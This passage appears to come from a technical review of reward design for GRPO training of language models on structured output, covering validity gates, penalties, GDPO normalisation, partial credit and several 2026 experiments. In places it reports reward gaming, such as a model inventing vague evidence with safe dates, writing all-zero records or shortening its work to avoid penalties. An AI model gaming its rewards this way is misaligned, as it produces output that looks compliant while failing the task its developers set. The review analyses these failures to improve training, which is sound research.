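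The limit depends only on how many outputs fail. In a group of 16 with one failure, the invalid output's advantage approaches −3.87 and each valid output's approaches 0.26. With 15 failures, the single valid output's advantage is 3.87 regardless of the floor and its score, because the group contains only two distinct rewards. A valid record that scores 0.3 therefore gets the same advantage as one that scores 0.9. If every output fails, all the advantages are zero.

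These advantages also show how a large penalty leads a GRPO model to the safe record from the previous section, which has zeros for every figure. Suppose that record scores 0.17 in a group with three full attempts, two that score 0.8 each and one that fails the gate.

| Floor penalty | Record of zeros | Each successful attempt | Failed attempt | Average over the three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
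| 0 | −0.76 | 0.99 | −1.22 | 0.25 |
| −10 | 0.48 | 0.62 | −1.73 | −0.16 |

The update favours attempting the whole invoice when the floor is 0, but it favours writing zeros when the floor is −10, even though two of the three attempts succeeded.

### Leaving out the standard deviation

Some versions of GRPO subtract the group mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, name two examples, Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose developers made the change to reduce a bias related to the difficulty of each question. The advantages in the four-record example then become:

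| Floor penalty | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.3 | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.20 |
| −10 | 2.95 | 2.65 | 2.35 | −7.95 |

Neighbouring valid records now stay 0.30 apart at every floor, so the penalty no longer compresses their differences. The signs do not change, because they depend only on the mean. A floor of −10 still reinforces the record that scored 0.3.

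The penalty also has no upper limit now. A group of four valid records might have advantages no larger than 0.3, so the invalid record dominates the update when a batch mixes such groups with the one above. Training programs often cap the length of the gradient or use an optimiser, such as Adam, that scales each step by the size of recent gradients. Either would shrink the quality differences along with the penalty, bringing back some of the compression that leaving out $\sigma$ was meant to remove.

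### Spread as a hidden weight

A penalty is one case of a more general effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of several rewards, and let $\sigma_j$ be the standard deviation of reward $j$ within the group and $A_i^{(j)}$ the advantage that output $i$ would have if reward $j$ were the only one. Then

$$A_i = \sum_j \frac{w_j\,\sigma_j}{\sigma}\, A_i^{(j)}$$

A reward's influence is its weight times its spread within the group. *TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) derives this for two rewards, and it follows because deviations from the mean add up. A format reward that every output in the group earns therefore has no influence, whatever its weight, and a reward with a wide spread can have more influence than one the designer considers more important.

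Group normalisation removes only the scale of the total reward. If a judge's scores were twice as far apart, their influence relative to the other components would double, and the designer would have to halve the judge's weight to compensate. El Hamraoui and colleagues suggest instead that normalisation removes the scale of their judge's score, so that a single weight is enough to balance it against the checks on form.

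GDPO removes the hidden weight by normalising each reward before adding them up. It computes advantages in three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Add the results, multiplied by the designer's weights.
3. Normalise the sums over the whole batch, so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards.

Liu and colleagues found that some runs failed to converge without the third step.

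Their main argument is that GRPO loses information. Suppose an invoice record earns 1 for being valid and another 1 for having the right total, and the model samples two records. The table compares the advantages, computed without the batch step.

| Total rewards of the two records | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −2 and 2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1 and 1 | −1 and 1 |

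GRPO gives the three groups the same advantages, although the second record is better on two criteria in one group and on only one in the others. (Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they divide by $G-1$ in the standard deviation.) Not dividing by the standard deviation also separates these groups, with advantages of 0.5 and 1. But in larger groups, this change adds only a few distinct sets of advantages by Liu and colleagues' count.

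In a group of two, GRPO still changes the model in the right direction and loses only information about how large the change should be. Larger groups can lose more. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that under GRPO, outputs with the same total reward always get the same advantage, even when their separate rewards differ. An accurate but incomplete caption can therefore get the same advantage as a complete but inaccurate one.

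Normalising each reward separately does not always distinguish outputs that earn the same total from different rewards. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three outputs that each have a total of 1, two from the first reward and one from the second. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the second reward is 1 exactly where the first is 0 and the two sets of normalised values cancel. Unequal weights would give the first two outputs a different advantage from the third.

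For a validity gate, the more useful property is that the size of the penalty no longer affects the result. In the four-record example, suppose validity and the score are separate rewards, and the invalid record scores 0. Normalising the validity reward on its own gives each valid record 0.58 and the invalid one −1.73, whether the penalty was −1 or −10. Adding the two normalised rewards gives 1.92, 1.02, 0.13 and −3.07 before the batch step. The gap between the best and worst valid records is the same as under GRPO with a floor of 0. To emphasise validity more, the designer has to raise its weight in the second step.

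However, dividing each reward by its own spread introduces a different hidden weight. For a pass-or-fail reward that a share $p$ of the group earns, the distance between a pass and a fail becomes $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 2 when half the outputs pass and 4.1 when 15 of 16 do, so a criterion counts most when nearly all outputs pass or nearly all fail. GDPO also magnifies tiny differences. If a brevity score differs by 0.001 within a group, that difference is scaled up until it counts as much as a large difference in correctness. Such rescaling can amplify exploits as well as noise, as it has with generated GPU kernels (small programs for graphics chips).

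### Results on tool calls, code and images

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on Qian and colleagues' tool-calling task, using the same training data, settings and rewards for format and correctness. The model sampled four responses per question over 100 training steps. The table gives average results on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark, over five runs.

| Model and method | Accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
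|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 17.88 | 4.74 |
| GRPO | 30.18 | 76.33 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26 | 0 |
| GDPO | 32.81 | 80.66 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.90 | 58.37 |
| GRPO | 39.20 | 81.64 |
| GDPO | 40.87 | 82.23 |

GDPO improved accuracy by 2.6 points on the smaller model and 1.7 on the larger. These gains are small compared with the differences between projects' results. Qian and colleagues reported 46.20% for the smaller model using GRPO and what should be the same recipe, although they may have averaged the test categories differently.

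Without dividing by the standard deviation, the model made nearly as many correct calls as with ordinary GRPO but never learned the required format, scoring 0%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability, but the different ranges of the two rewards may be another explanation. Correctness runs from −3 to 3, so it can differ by 6 within a group, while format can differ by only 1. When all four responses are equally correct and one breaks the format, ordinary GRPO gives that response an advantage of −1.73, the same as for any other lone failure. Without the division, it gets −0.75, while a lone failure on correctness can get as much as −4.5, so format contributes little to the update. If so, a larger weight on format might have prevented the failure.

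The unequal ranges also complicate the comparison between GRPO and GDPO, because normalising each reward separately both keeps the rewards distinct and changes the balance between format and correctness. Liu and colleagues did not compare GDPO with a version of GRPO whose rewards had equal ranges. Qian and colleagues came close to this when they shrank the correctness reward to between −1 and 1, and the smaller model's accuracy fell by 6.7 points. This is some evidence that rebalancing alone does not explain GDPO's gain in accuracy, but rebalancing could still explain the gain in format.

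In an experiment on code, the choice of rewards mattered more than the normalisation. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model was rewarded for the share of tests passed and for staying within a length limit, and a second set of runs added a reward of 1 for code that ran without errors. On the CodeContests benchmark, the added reward cut the share of programs with errors from 14.1% to 3.9% under GRPO and from 13.2% to 2.5% under GDPO. Switching between the two normalisation methods changed that share by only about 1 point. With all three rewards, the two methods' pass rates were within a point of each other on all four benchmarks.

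*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) compares GDPO with GRPO on a different kind of structured output. The model looks at an image and writes a description, a list of relations between objects, its reasoning and an answer, each in its own tags. One of the rewards is for putting the tags in the right order. GDPO was about 2 points more accurate than GRPO on average, and under GRPO the rewards fell sharply towards the end of training in most settings. However, in the setup that Chen and colleagues recommend, the gain with their Qwen2.5 model was only 0.1 points on each of two benchmarks. They say that they have not isolated separate normalisation as the cause. According to their appendix, they added the format reward to the answer reward before normalising, so the experiment may not test the separation of form from content.

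Ye and colleagues also report better results than GRPO when they normalise accuracy, completeness and fluency separately. Their reward includes a length gate that sets the fluency credit to zero when a caption is much shorter or longer than the reference. Separate normalisation suits this kind of gate because a caption that fails it drops in the fluency comparison, but the differences in accuracy and completeness keep their full size until the batch step rescales everything.

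### Conditional credit compared with weights

Liu and colleagues observed gains on an easy reward offsetting losses on a harder one in mathematics, where a response earned 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying under 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness later recovered under both methods, more so under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

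The usual remedy is to change the weights. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, this time with a 7-billion-parameter model. Because only relative gaps count, a length weight of 0.25 has the same effect as keeping the length weight at 1 and raising the correctness weight to 4. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the share of responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. The share rose clearly only at 0.25.

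They then gave the length credit only to responses whose answers were also correct. The table averages their results for the larger model over five mathematics benchmarks, where the two rewards had equal weights. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its responses were too long.

| Method | Length credit | Accuracy (%) | Too long (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Always | 68.3 | 0.9 |
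| GRPO | Only if correct | 68.3 | 10.7 |
| GDPO | Always | 68.9 | 0.2 |
| GDPO | Only if correct | 70.3 | 4.9 |

The condition relaxed the pressure for short responses under both methods, but average accuracy rose only under GDPO. On AIME, which has the hardest problems, accuracy rose under both, from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The model had scored 55.4% before training, so three of the four combinations made it worse on those problems. The condition also made the effect of the weights more predictable, with the share of long responses rising steadily as the weight on length fell from 1 to 0.25.

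Liu and colleagues recommend making the easier reward depend on the harder one. A validity gate usually does the opposite by making credit for content depend on form, which is often easier to get right. Their experiment therefore supports putting conditions on extras, such as a brevity bonus that only accurate records can earn, more strongly than it supports gating content on validity.

### Four versions of one reward

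Zhang and Stadie had to balance validity, a strict rule and a graded score in the same reward, and they describe what went wrong with each attempt. They train models to forecast events that have already happened, such as stock returns, athletes' salaries and court decisions, using only information from before a cutoff date. The test would be meaningless if the model remembered the outcome from its training data. The model writes a JSON record with a list of dated evidence, a paragraph of reasoning that cites it and a prediction. Any item dated after the cutoff counts as a leak. Because the model could give a false date, a second language model corrects implausible dates.

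In the first version, the reward was a weighted sum of a term for avoiding leaks and a term for accuracy. The weight on avoiding leaks fell from 0.95 to 0.80 during training. Within 50 steps, the share of evidence cited in the reasoning fell from 88% to 53%, as the model invented vague items with safe dates. By step 200, over 90% of records failed to parse, up from 2%. Zhang and Stadie explain that malformed records received a single blended penalty, which was too weak to override the pressure to avoid leaks.

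For the second version they introduced a gate that applies to the whole group. Writing $n_i$ for the number of leaks in output $i$ and $q_i$ for its task score multiplied by a factor for citing evidence, the reward, apart from small bonuses, is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} e^{-0.5\,n_i} & \text{if any output in the group leaks} \\ q_i & \text{if no output in the group leaks} \end{cases}$$

With the group gate, if any output in a group has a leak, an output with no leaks gets a reward of 1, an output with one leak gets 0.61, and accuracy doesn't affect the reward. If no output has a leak, the reward depends only on quality. An extremely large floor penalty has almost the same effect in GRPO, because one invalid output nearly erases the differences in quality among the rest. The group gate is designed to have this effect, and it also distinguishes outputs with few leaks from outputs with many.

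If each output leaks with probability $q$, a group of $G$ outputs is clean, meaning that none of them leaks, with probability $(1-q)^G$. The final version uses groups of 12, so 7% of groups are clean at a leak rate of 20%, and 54% are clean at a rate of 5%. As the leak rate falls, training therefore shifts from reducing leaks to improving accuracy, without a schedule. In the salary task with the newer of two Qwen models, no groups were clean at the start of training, half were clean by step 25, and 81% were clean by the end, at step 211.

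Zhang and Stadie argue that a model cannot gain by accepting leaks, because a leaking group loses access to the accuracy reward. But GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels any loss that all the outputs share. In a group of 12 where one output has a single leak, that output becomes less likely only because it gets 0.61 while the other 11 get 1. A leaking group can even have a higher average reward than a clean one. This group averages 0.97, while the trained models' average task scores were between 0.63 and 0.80. The gate can still discourage leaks, but only through the comparison within the group.

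The second version stabilised how the model cited evidence. Then, with a different model, gpt-oss-20b, training began to degenerate at step 35 and stopped at step 63. Zhang and Stadie give three causes: weights that dampened the gradient, equal penalties for near misses and completely malformed records, and a format penalty without a limit. The format penalty made the negative advantages 11 to 99 times as large as the positive ones.

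The limit derived earlier gives exactly 11 to 1 for one failure in a group of 12, and no 12 advantages that sum to zero can exceed that ratio. If the second version also used groups of 12, a ratio of 99 to 1 means the penalty was applied after normalisation and was not rescaled.

The third version capped the penalty. Let $a$ be the list of advantages of the valid outputs in a group. When at least two outputs are valid, each parse failure receives the advantage

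$$A_{\text{fail}} = \max\big(\min(a) - 1,\; -5\max(a)\big)$$

The first term sets a failure's advantage one unit below that of the worst valid output, and the second limits the
size of the penalty to five times the largest positive advantage. In the four-record example, normalising the three valid records separately gives them advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and the parse failure gets −2.22. Unlike a floor of −10, this design discourages the poor valid record.

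The cap can rank a parse failure above the worst valid output, although Zhang and Stadie say the penalty always ranks it below. Suppose a group of 12 has ten equally good outputs, one valid output with a leak, and one parse failure. Normalising the 11 valid outputs gives the good ones 0.32 and the leaking one −3.16. The cap then sets the parse failure at −1.58, which is higher than the score of the valid output with a leak. This can happen whenever a group has one poor valid output and at least six equally good ones, which is likely to become common as leaks get rarer.

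The third version also reduced the penalty for near misses. Zhang and Stadie reasoned that long records which fail to parse often contain useful work and a mistake near the end, so they reduced the penalty in proportion to length. Their formula leaves 50% of the penalty at 32,000 characters, although the paper's text gives 30%. Length is a crude measure of how close a record is to valid, and a model could lower its penalty by writing more.

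Training no longer degenerated, but one of the Qwen models began to write shorter records. Its evidence lists shrank from 7–9 items to 3–5, and its reasoning from over 150 words to 60–80. The accuracy reward did not depend on either, so for the fourth version Zhang and Stadie multiplied it by two further factors, which reduce the credit for fewer than eight evidence items or fewer than 120 words of reasoning. A record with four items and 60 words keeps a quarter of its credit. They set these targets near or below what the untrained model normally wrote, so that the factors penalise a decline without requiring longer records. In all six final training runs, the number of items and the length of the reasoning stayed close to those of the untrained models.

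Each version after the first was a repair of the previous one, so comparing the four does not isolate the effect of any one change. The failures appeared on different models. The third version also lowered the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are, and loosened the clipping of updates, and the fourth added a KL penalty. A KL penalty alone might have reduced the parse failures in the first version, for example.

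The final method as a whole lowered the share of leaked evidence in all six combinations of model and task. The share ranged from 2.1% to 12.7% with a prompt alone, and from 0.6% to 3.7% with the final method. Task scores rose in five of the six combinations. The exception was the newer model on stock returns, whose score fell from 0.690 to 0.630. Before training, 12.7% of its evidence had come from after the cutoff, so part of its original score probably came from knowing the answer.

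## When few outputs pass the check

A hard validity check can leave GRPO without a training signal. If every output in a group fails, they all receive the same floor penalty, so each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, no matter how large the penalty is.

If training uses a KL penalty, the penalty still acts on such a group. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) point out in *VeriGate* that it then pulls the model back towards the reference copy, which can undo earlier learning on hard prompts.

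### How often a whole group fails

Suppose each output for a prompt passes the gate with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $G$ outputs then fail with probability

$$P(\text{all fail}) = (1-p)^G$$

| Valid rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | Under 0.01% |

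The model can learn something about validity from a single valid output in a group, because that output gets a large positive advantage. To learn which valid outputs are better, it needs at least two in the same group. When 5% of outputs are valid, only 6% of groups of 8 contain two or more valid outputs, compared with 84% of groups of 64.

The formula applies to a single prompt, and the valid rate varies between prompts. If half the prompts have a valid rate of 10% and the other half never produce a valid output, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups of 8 and 50% of groups of 64 contain no valid output. Applying the formula to the average valid rate can therefore overstate how much larger groups help.

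A group also lacks a signal when all its outputs are valid and receive the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and a valid rate of 95%, this happens in 66% of groups of 8. A graded score restores the signal unless the outputs also have equal scores. If all the records are perfect, the model has nothing left to learn from that prompt. If they all have the same wrong date, the model still has something to learn, but the group contains no better record for comparison. Changing the gate would not help in either case.

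Agrawal and colleagues measured the share of mathematics problems on which a model earned no reward. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this share fell from 45.6% before training to 39.9% after one pass through the data on the MATH dataset, and only from 82.9% to 78.2% on the harder DAPO-MATH. The 7-billion-parameter version's share on DAPO-MATH was only slightly lower, falling from 79.2% to 77.5%.

*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared checkpoints from two variants of GRPO and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's relative performance. This fits the idea that such problems hold learning back, but a weaker model would fail on more problems anyway.

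### Warm-up, larger groups and discarded groups

Supervised warm-up on valid examples raises the valid rate before reinforcement learning starts, but Lu and colleagues could not generate such examples at scale for complex schemas. A developer can instead collect the model's own valid outputs. At a valid rate of 5%, each one takes 20 attempts on average, and most will come from prompts the model already handles fairly well.

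*SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a warm-up before reinforcement learning for models that coordinate the players in two video games, the cooking game Overcooked and the team battle game Honor of Kings. The model writes a structured list of actions for each player, including instructions to wait for a teammate. The warm-up examples came from recorded matches and a stronger model. In Honor of Kings, the model completed 79.0% of tasks after the warm-up and 86.3% after reinforcement learning.

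Larger groups need no examples but take more computation. For a 90% chance of at least one valid output, a group needs about $2.3/p$ samples, where $p$ is the probability that a sample is valid. That is 45 samples when $p$ is 5%, 230 at 1% and about 2,300 at 0.1%.

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) gives an example where even large groups failed. The model had to press coloured buttons in the order of a passcode. When the code was green-blue-red, the untrained model succeeded in 60% of attempts, and training with groups of 16 attempts raised this to 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, groups of 256 contained no success and the model learned nothing. If there were only three buttons, random presses would almost certainly have found the code in 256 attempts. But the model was more likely to produce other sequences, and because it sampled each attempt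 independently, it could repeat ones that had already failed.

Another option is to discard groups with identical rewards. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), DAPO replaces them with new samples, while GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. If 5% of outputs are valid, replacement requires sampling about three groups of 8 to get one with differing rewards, and if 1% are valid, about thirteen. Replacement fills each update with informative groups, but it does not help the model with prompts it always fails. In Agrawal and colleagues' tests on six mathematics benchmarks, DAPO averaged 24.6% and ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8%.

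### Easier prompts first

Easier prompts can help even when the model never succeeds on the hard ones. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a graph search task on which the base model never produced a correct answer. They tried methods that add denser rewards, encourage varied outputs or assign credit more precisely, and none worked. Adding easier samples to the training set eventually let the model solve the original task, without any change to the algorithm.

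*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that training on easier prompts can raise the success rate on a hard prompt just enough for its groups to contain both successes and failures.

Invoices can be ordered by difficulty, from short to long. Suppose the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each line right, and one wrong line makes the record invalid. It would then pass the gate on 86% of three-line invoices and on 44% of invoices with 16 lines, the median in the STAGE tests. On the longest STAGE invoice, with 392 lines, it would pass about twice in a billion attempts, so no practical group size would help. If training on short invoices raised the accuracy per line to 99.5%, the model would pass on the longest invoice 14% of the time.

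The designer has to find or create the easier prompts, and some of the training covers tasks the model can nearly do already. Short invoices may also fail to teach skills that only long ones require, such as following a line item onto the next page.

### Credit below the gate

Invalid outputs can also earn different rewards according to how badly they fail. CodeRL, a method that Le and colleagues introduced in 2022, used a ladder of four rewards for generated programs:

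- −1 if the program does not compile
- −0.6 if it crashes when run
- −0.3 if it runs but fails a test
- 1 if it passes every test

CodeRL predates GRPO, but its lower reward levels would be useful in GRPO's group comparison. If half the programs in a group did not compile and the rest crashed, their advantages would be −1 and 1, respectively, so the model would learn to write code that compiles. But the crashing programs would be reinforced as strongly as correct programs in a group that was half correct.

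You and colleagues' reward for game plans makes the penalty for bad syntax depend on how much of the response is malformed:

$$R = 0.15\,R_{\text{frac}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{eff}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{len}} + 0.45\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}] - P$$

$R_{\text{frac}}$ is the share of the plan's actions that the players complete, and $R_{\text{eff}}$ rewards fast success. $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for responses of 100 to 500 tokens and lower outside that range. The penalty $P$ depends on how the plan fails:

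- A deadlock, in which players wait for each other indefinitely, costs 1.0.
- A reference to a target that does not exist costs 0.3.
- A syntax error costs 0.1 times the share of malformed instructions, or the full 0.1 if the whole response is unreadable.
- Running out of time costs nothing extra.

The table gives the reward for some responses of the ideal length.

| Outcome | Credit | Penalty | Reward |
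|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response unreadable | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| One instruction in ten malformed, no action completed | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Half the actions completed, then a non-existent target | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Half the actions completed, then a deadlock | 0.33 | 1.00 | −0.68 |
| Half the actions completed, then out of time | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| All actions completed, success in half the time allowed | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.93 |

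GRPO rescales differences in reward, so a group of unreadable and slightly malformed plans still provides a learning signal even though their rewards differ by only 0.09. Zhang and Stadie's lower penalty for long outputs that nearly pass the check serves the same purpose.

But the reward ranks some failures in the wrong order. A readable plan that fails on a non-existent target can earn at most 0.10, less than the 0.15 for unreadable text of the right length. You et al. describe syntax errors as heavily penalised in their main text, but in their appendix they give these errors the smallest penalty apart from the one for running out of time. The misordering may have done little harm, because the warm-up had already taught the model the syntax. They did not compare this reward with a hard gate.

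Rewarding correct form can also distract the model from the task. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewards for format and syntax rose quickly and levelled off, while the reward from running tests stayed low and noisy. The paper warns that the easy rewards can overwhelm the test reward unless the designer weights or normalises them carefully.

Whether partial credit helps also depends on how difficult its components are. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts with two constraints. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only for meeting both. When one constraint was initially much easier than the other, the model could learn only the easier one with partial credit, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases with similarly unequal constraints, the model learned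 both quickly with partial credit, and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Partial credit only when every output fails

Agrawal and colleagues limit these risks by using partial credit only in groups where every answer is wrong. In all other groups, their method, VeriGate, is ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, so credit for a failed answer never competes with the reward for a correct one.

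The partial credit comes from a process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution. VeriGate uses its scores in three steps:

1. Each step's credit is the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps.
2. Subtracting the mean of these sums over the group and dividing by their standard deviation gives each step an advantage.
3. Every token in a step receives that step's advantage.

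The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct over six mathematics benchmarks after training with different rewards.

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Process score for the whole answer, in every group | 10.0 |
| Process score for the whole answer, only if all answers fail | 26.7 |
| Process scores for each step, in every group | 21.7 |
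| Process scores for each step, only if all answers fail (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Restricting the process scores to failed groups mattered more than how the method calculated them. Without this restriction, both versions did worse than GRPO with no process scores.

VeriGate improves on GRPO by 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 points for the 7-billion-parameter version. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which give a lot of weight to benchmarks with low scores. For the smaller model, more than two thirds of the improvement came from one benchmark, AMC, where accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

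The fallback also did little for the hardest problems. Agrawal and colleagues trained models separately on prompts that still gave no reward after one pass of GRPO, and correctness stayed close to zero with every method. A process reward model can score one wrong solution above another without leading the model being trained to a correct one.

For structured output, the same design could use a hard validity check whenever a group contains at least one valid record, and count malformed fields only when it contains none. This version might be safer because a parser's error count is harder to game than a neural network's judgement. Agrawal and colleagues tested the design only on mathematics.

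### The Hero experiment

Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of a hard and a softened gate in *Beyond Inference-Time Search*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, and named the result Hero, to write Python programs that solve a selection problem. Each program must find the set of items with the highest total value that obeys strict rules. Pairs of items can add to or subtract from that value. Under the rules, some items require others, some exclude each other, and the number of items is limited both overall and within groups.

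They used GRPO with groups of 64 and no KL penalty. Memory allowed only four prompts per update, so the model saw 360 prompts in 90 updates. The reward was

$$r = 0.1\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{exec}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{nom}}$$

The last term, $R_{\text{nom}}$, depends on the value of the selection, which Massoudi and colleagues normalise to a score $s$ between 0 and 1. Writing $N$ for the number of rules broken, the two versions of this term were

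$$R_{\text{nom}}^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } N = 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } N > 0 \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{nom}}^{\text{soft}} = \max(0,\; s - 0.15N)$$

Everything else stayed the same. The table gives averages over three training runs for each gate, tested on 1,000 problems. The gap is how far a selection's value falls below the best value any method found, and an infeasible selection counts as a gap of 100%. The last column is calculated from the other two.

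| Gate | Feasible (%) | Average gap (%) | Gap of feasible selections alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 97.8 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| Softened | 57.4 | 43.5 | 1.6 |

Almost all of the softened gate's disadvantage therefore came from more frequent rule violations. It did not make the feasible selections worse, although the problems solved with it may have been easier.

The size of the penalty may explain this. Under the softened gate, the penalty for breaking one rule lowered the total reward by about 0.17, so a violation still increased the total whenever it raised the normalised score by more than 0.24. Such gains are plausible in a problem where pairs of items strongly affect each other's value. A larger penalty per violation would have brought the softened gate closer to the hard one. The experiment is therefore evidence against a penalty this small relative to the score, but it does not rule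 out all softened gates.

#### Why the hard gate did not starve learning

Massoudi and colleagues repeated the training with more detailed logs and found that 85.83% of groups contained at least one feasible selection. The average number of feasible selections per group rose from 23 of 64 early in training to 51 late in training. Even the untrained model found a feasible selection for 85.6% of the test problems when given 64 attempts at each. Groups therefore usually contained successes to compare with failures under the hard gate.

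The remaining groups, about 14% of the total, had no feasible selection, too many to be chance. If every problem had the average feasible rate of 59%, a group of 64 would practically never have none. The share was 11% early in training, 18% in the middle and 14% at the end, which is hard to reconcile with a final feasible rate of 97.8% on the test problems.

Hero's reward also gave infeasible programs some credit outside the gate, under both versions. The format term paid for putting the reasoning and the code in the right blocks. The execution term had several parts:

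- 0.1 for running without an error and 0.1 for producing a selection
- 0.2 for containing a word such as "graph" or "neighbor", which fell to 0.04 after 40% of training
- 0.3 for a feasible selection, or a deduction of 0.03 for each broken rule, up to 0.2
- a deduction of 0.2 for code that mentioned sorting and weights but not interactions between items

Training could therefore still favour programs that broke fewer rules, even in a group with no feasible selection. After the 0.2 weighting, each broken rule lowered the reward by only 0.006, but group normalisation can turn small differences into large advantages. The experiment compared two ways of rewarding the value of a selection, and neither put a pure hard gate on the total reward.

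This credit seems to have helped. When Massoudi and colleagues replaced the execution term with a simpler one, the feasible rate fell to an average of 74.8% and varied widely between runs. The simpler term removed the word checks and also gave half credit to programs that ran but broke rules, so it is unclear which change caused the drop.

#### Sensitivity to the score

The result also depends on how the reward normalises the value of a selection. Massoudi and colleagues divide that value by an estimate of the best possible one, which they calculate from the average positive interaction between items. In another experiment, they used the largest interactions instead, which raises the estimate and lowers the scores. The credit for a feasible selection is then smaller relative to the fixed credit for form.

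With this change, the average feasible rate fell from 97.8% to 70.4%, even though the gate was still hard. The three runs reached 57.5%, 55.2% and 98.5%, so two of them ended close to the softened gate's average. A hard gate was not enough to produce feasible selections reliably, and a different normalisation might also have changed the softened gate's result. Massoudi and colleagues also used the hard-gated method on a scheduling problem, where 99.3% of solutions were feasible, but they did not report results for a softened gate there.

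### When a hard gate starves learning

The case against hard gates is that they give the model too little to learn from when it rarely succeeds, so the designer should soften them. This argument has four premises:

1. Most groups contain no valid output.
2. All invalid outputs get the same reward.
3. The model cannot learn the missing skill from other prompts.
4. Credit for invalid outputs would lead the model to valid ones.

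If every prompt has the same valid rate, more than half of all groups contain no valid output when that rate is below 8.3% for groups of 8, 4.2% for groups of 16 or 1.1% for groups of 64. Hero was far above these thresholds even early in training, when 36% of its attempts were feasible.

A pure hard gate gives all invalid outputs the same reward, whatever fraction of outputs is valid, but this stops learning only in groups where every output fails. Many rewards with a hard gate, including Hero's, also have terms outside the gate that vary among invalid outputs.

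A model can learn the missing skill from other prompts if they require similar abilities and it sometimes succeeds on them. A valid rate near zero on long invoices is therefore less serious if the rate on short ones is 50%. The premise is most plausible when the rate is near zero on every prompt, as it was in Prakash and Buvanesh's task before they added easier samples.

Credit for invalid outputs can help when very few outputs are valid, but only if the model can reach a valid output through small improvements. Prakash and Buvanesh's dense rewards did not meet this condition. Credit for each test a program passes may come closer, because going from three of ten tests to four is a real step towards passing all ten. When more outputs are valid, credit for invalid ones is less necessary and can do harm, as it did in Hero and in the hard-gate comparison in *H²R*.

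A hard gate is therefore most likely to leave the model too little signal to learn from when the valid rate is below a few per cent on all prompts, groups are small and the reward has no other terms. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), Verma similarly recommends that, for agents that complete tasks in several steps, credit for the steps should depend on completing the task only after the model has begun to succeed sometimes.

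### Gates that tighten during training

Because the valid rate changes during training, the best gate at the start may not be the best one later. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a switch between two rewards on programming puzzles with Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For the first 100 steps, programs earned credit for each test they passed, and after that they earned a reward only if they passed every test. The model improved faster and more steadily than one trained with the strict reward from the start, which sometimes got worse. The model had rare successes on this task at the start, but the paper also describes the early credit as a way to make learning possible on tasks where the model never succeeds.

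*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) supports using partial credit early in training but gives less reason to keep it. Rewarding the share of tests passed sped up early learning compared with an all-or-nothing reward. By the end, accuracy with one attempt per problem was only slightly higher, and the chance of solving a problem in many attempts was lower. The two rewards led to different outcomes on only 97 training tasks, so partial credit did not make a large new set of problems solvable.

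Some methods tighten the reward in stages or adjust it to the model's current ability. *DHRCL* (2026) trains models to write code in three stages, which emphasise syntax, then execution, then passing the tests. In the first stage, the reward for program $i$ in a group is

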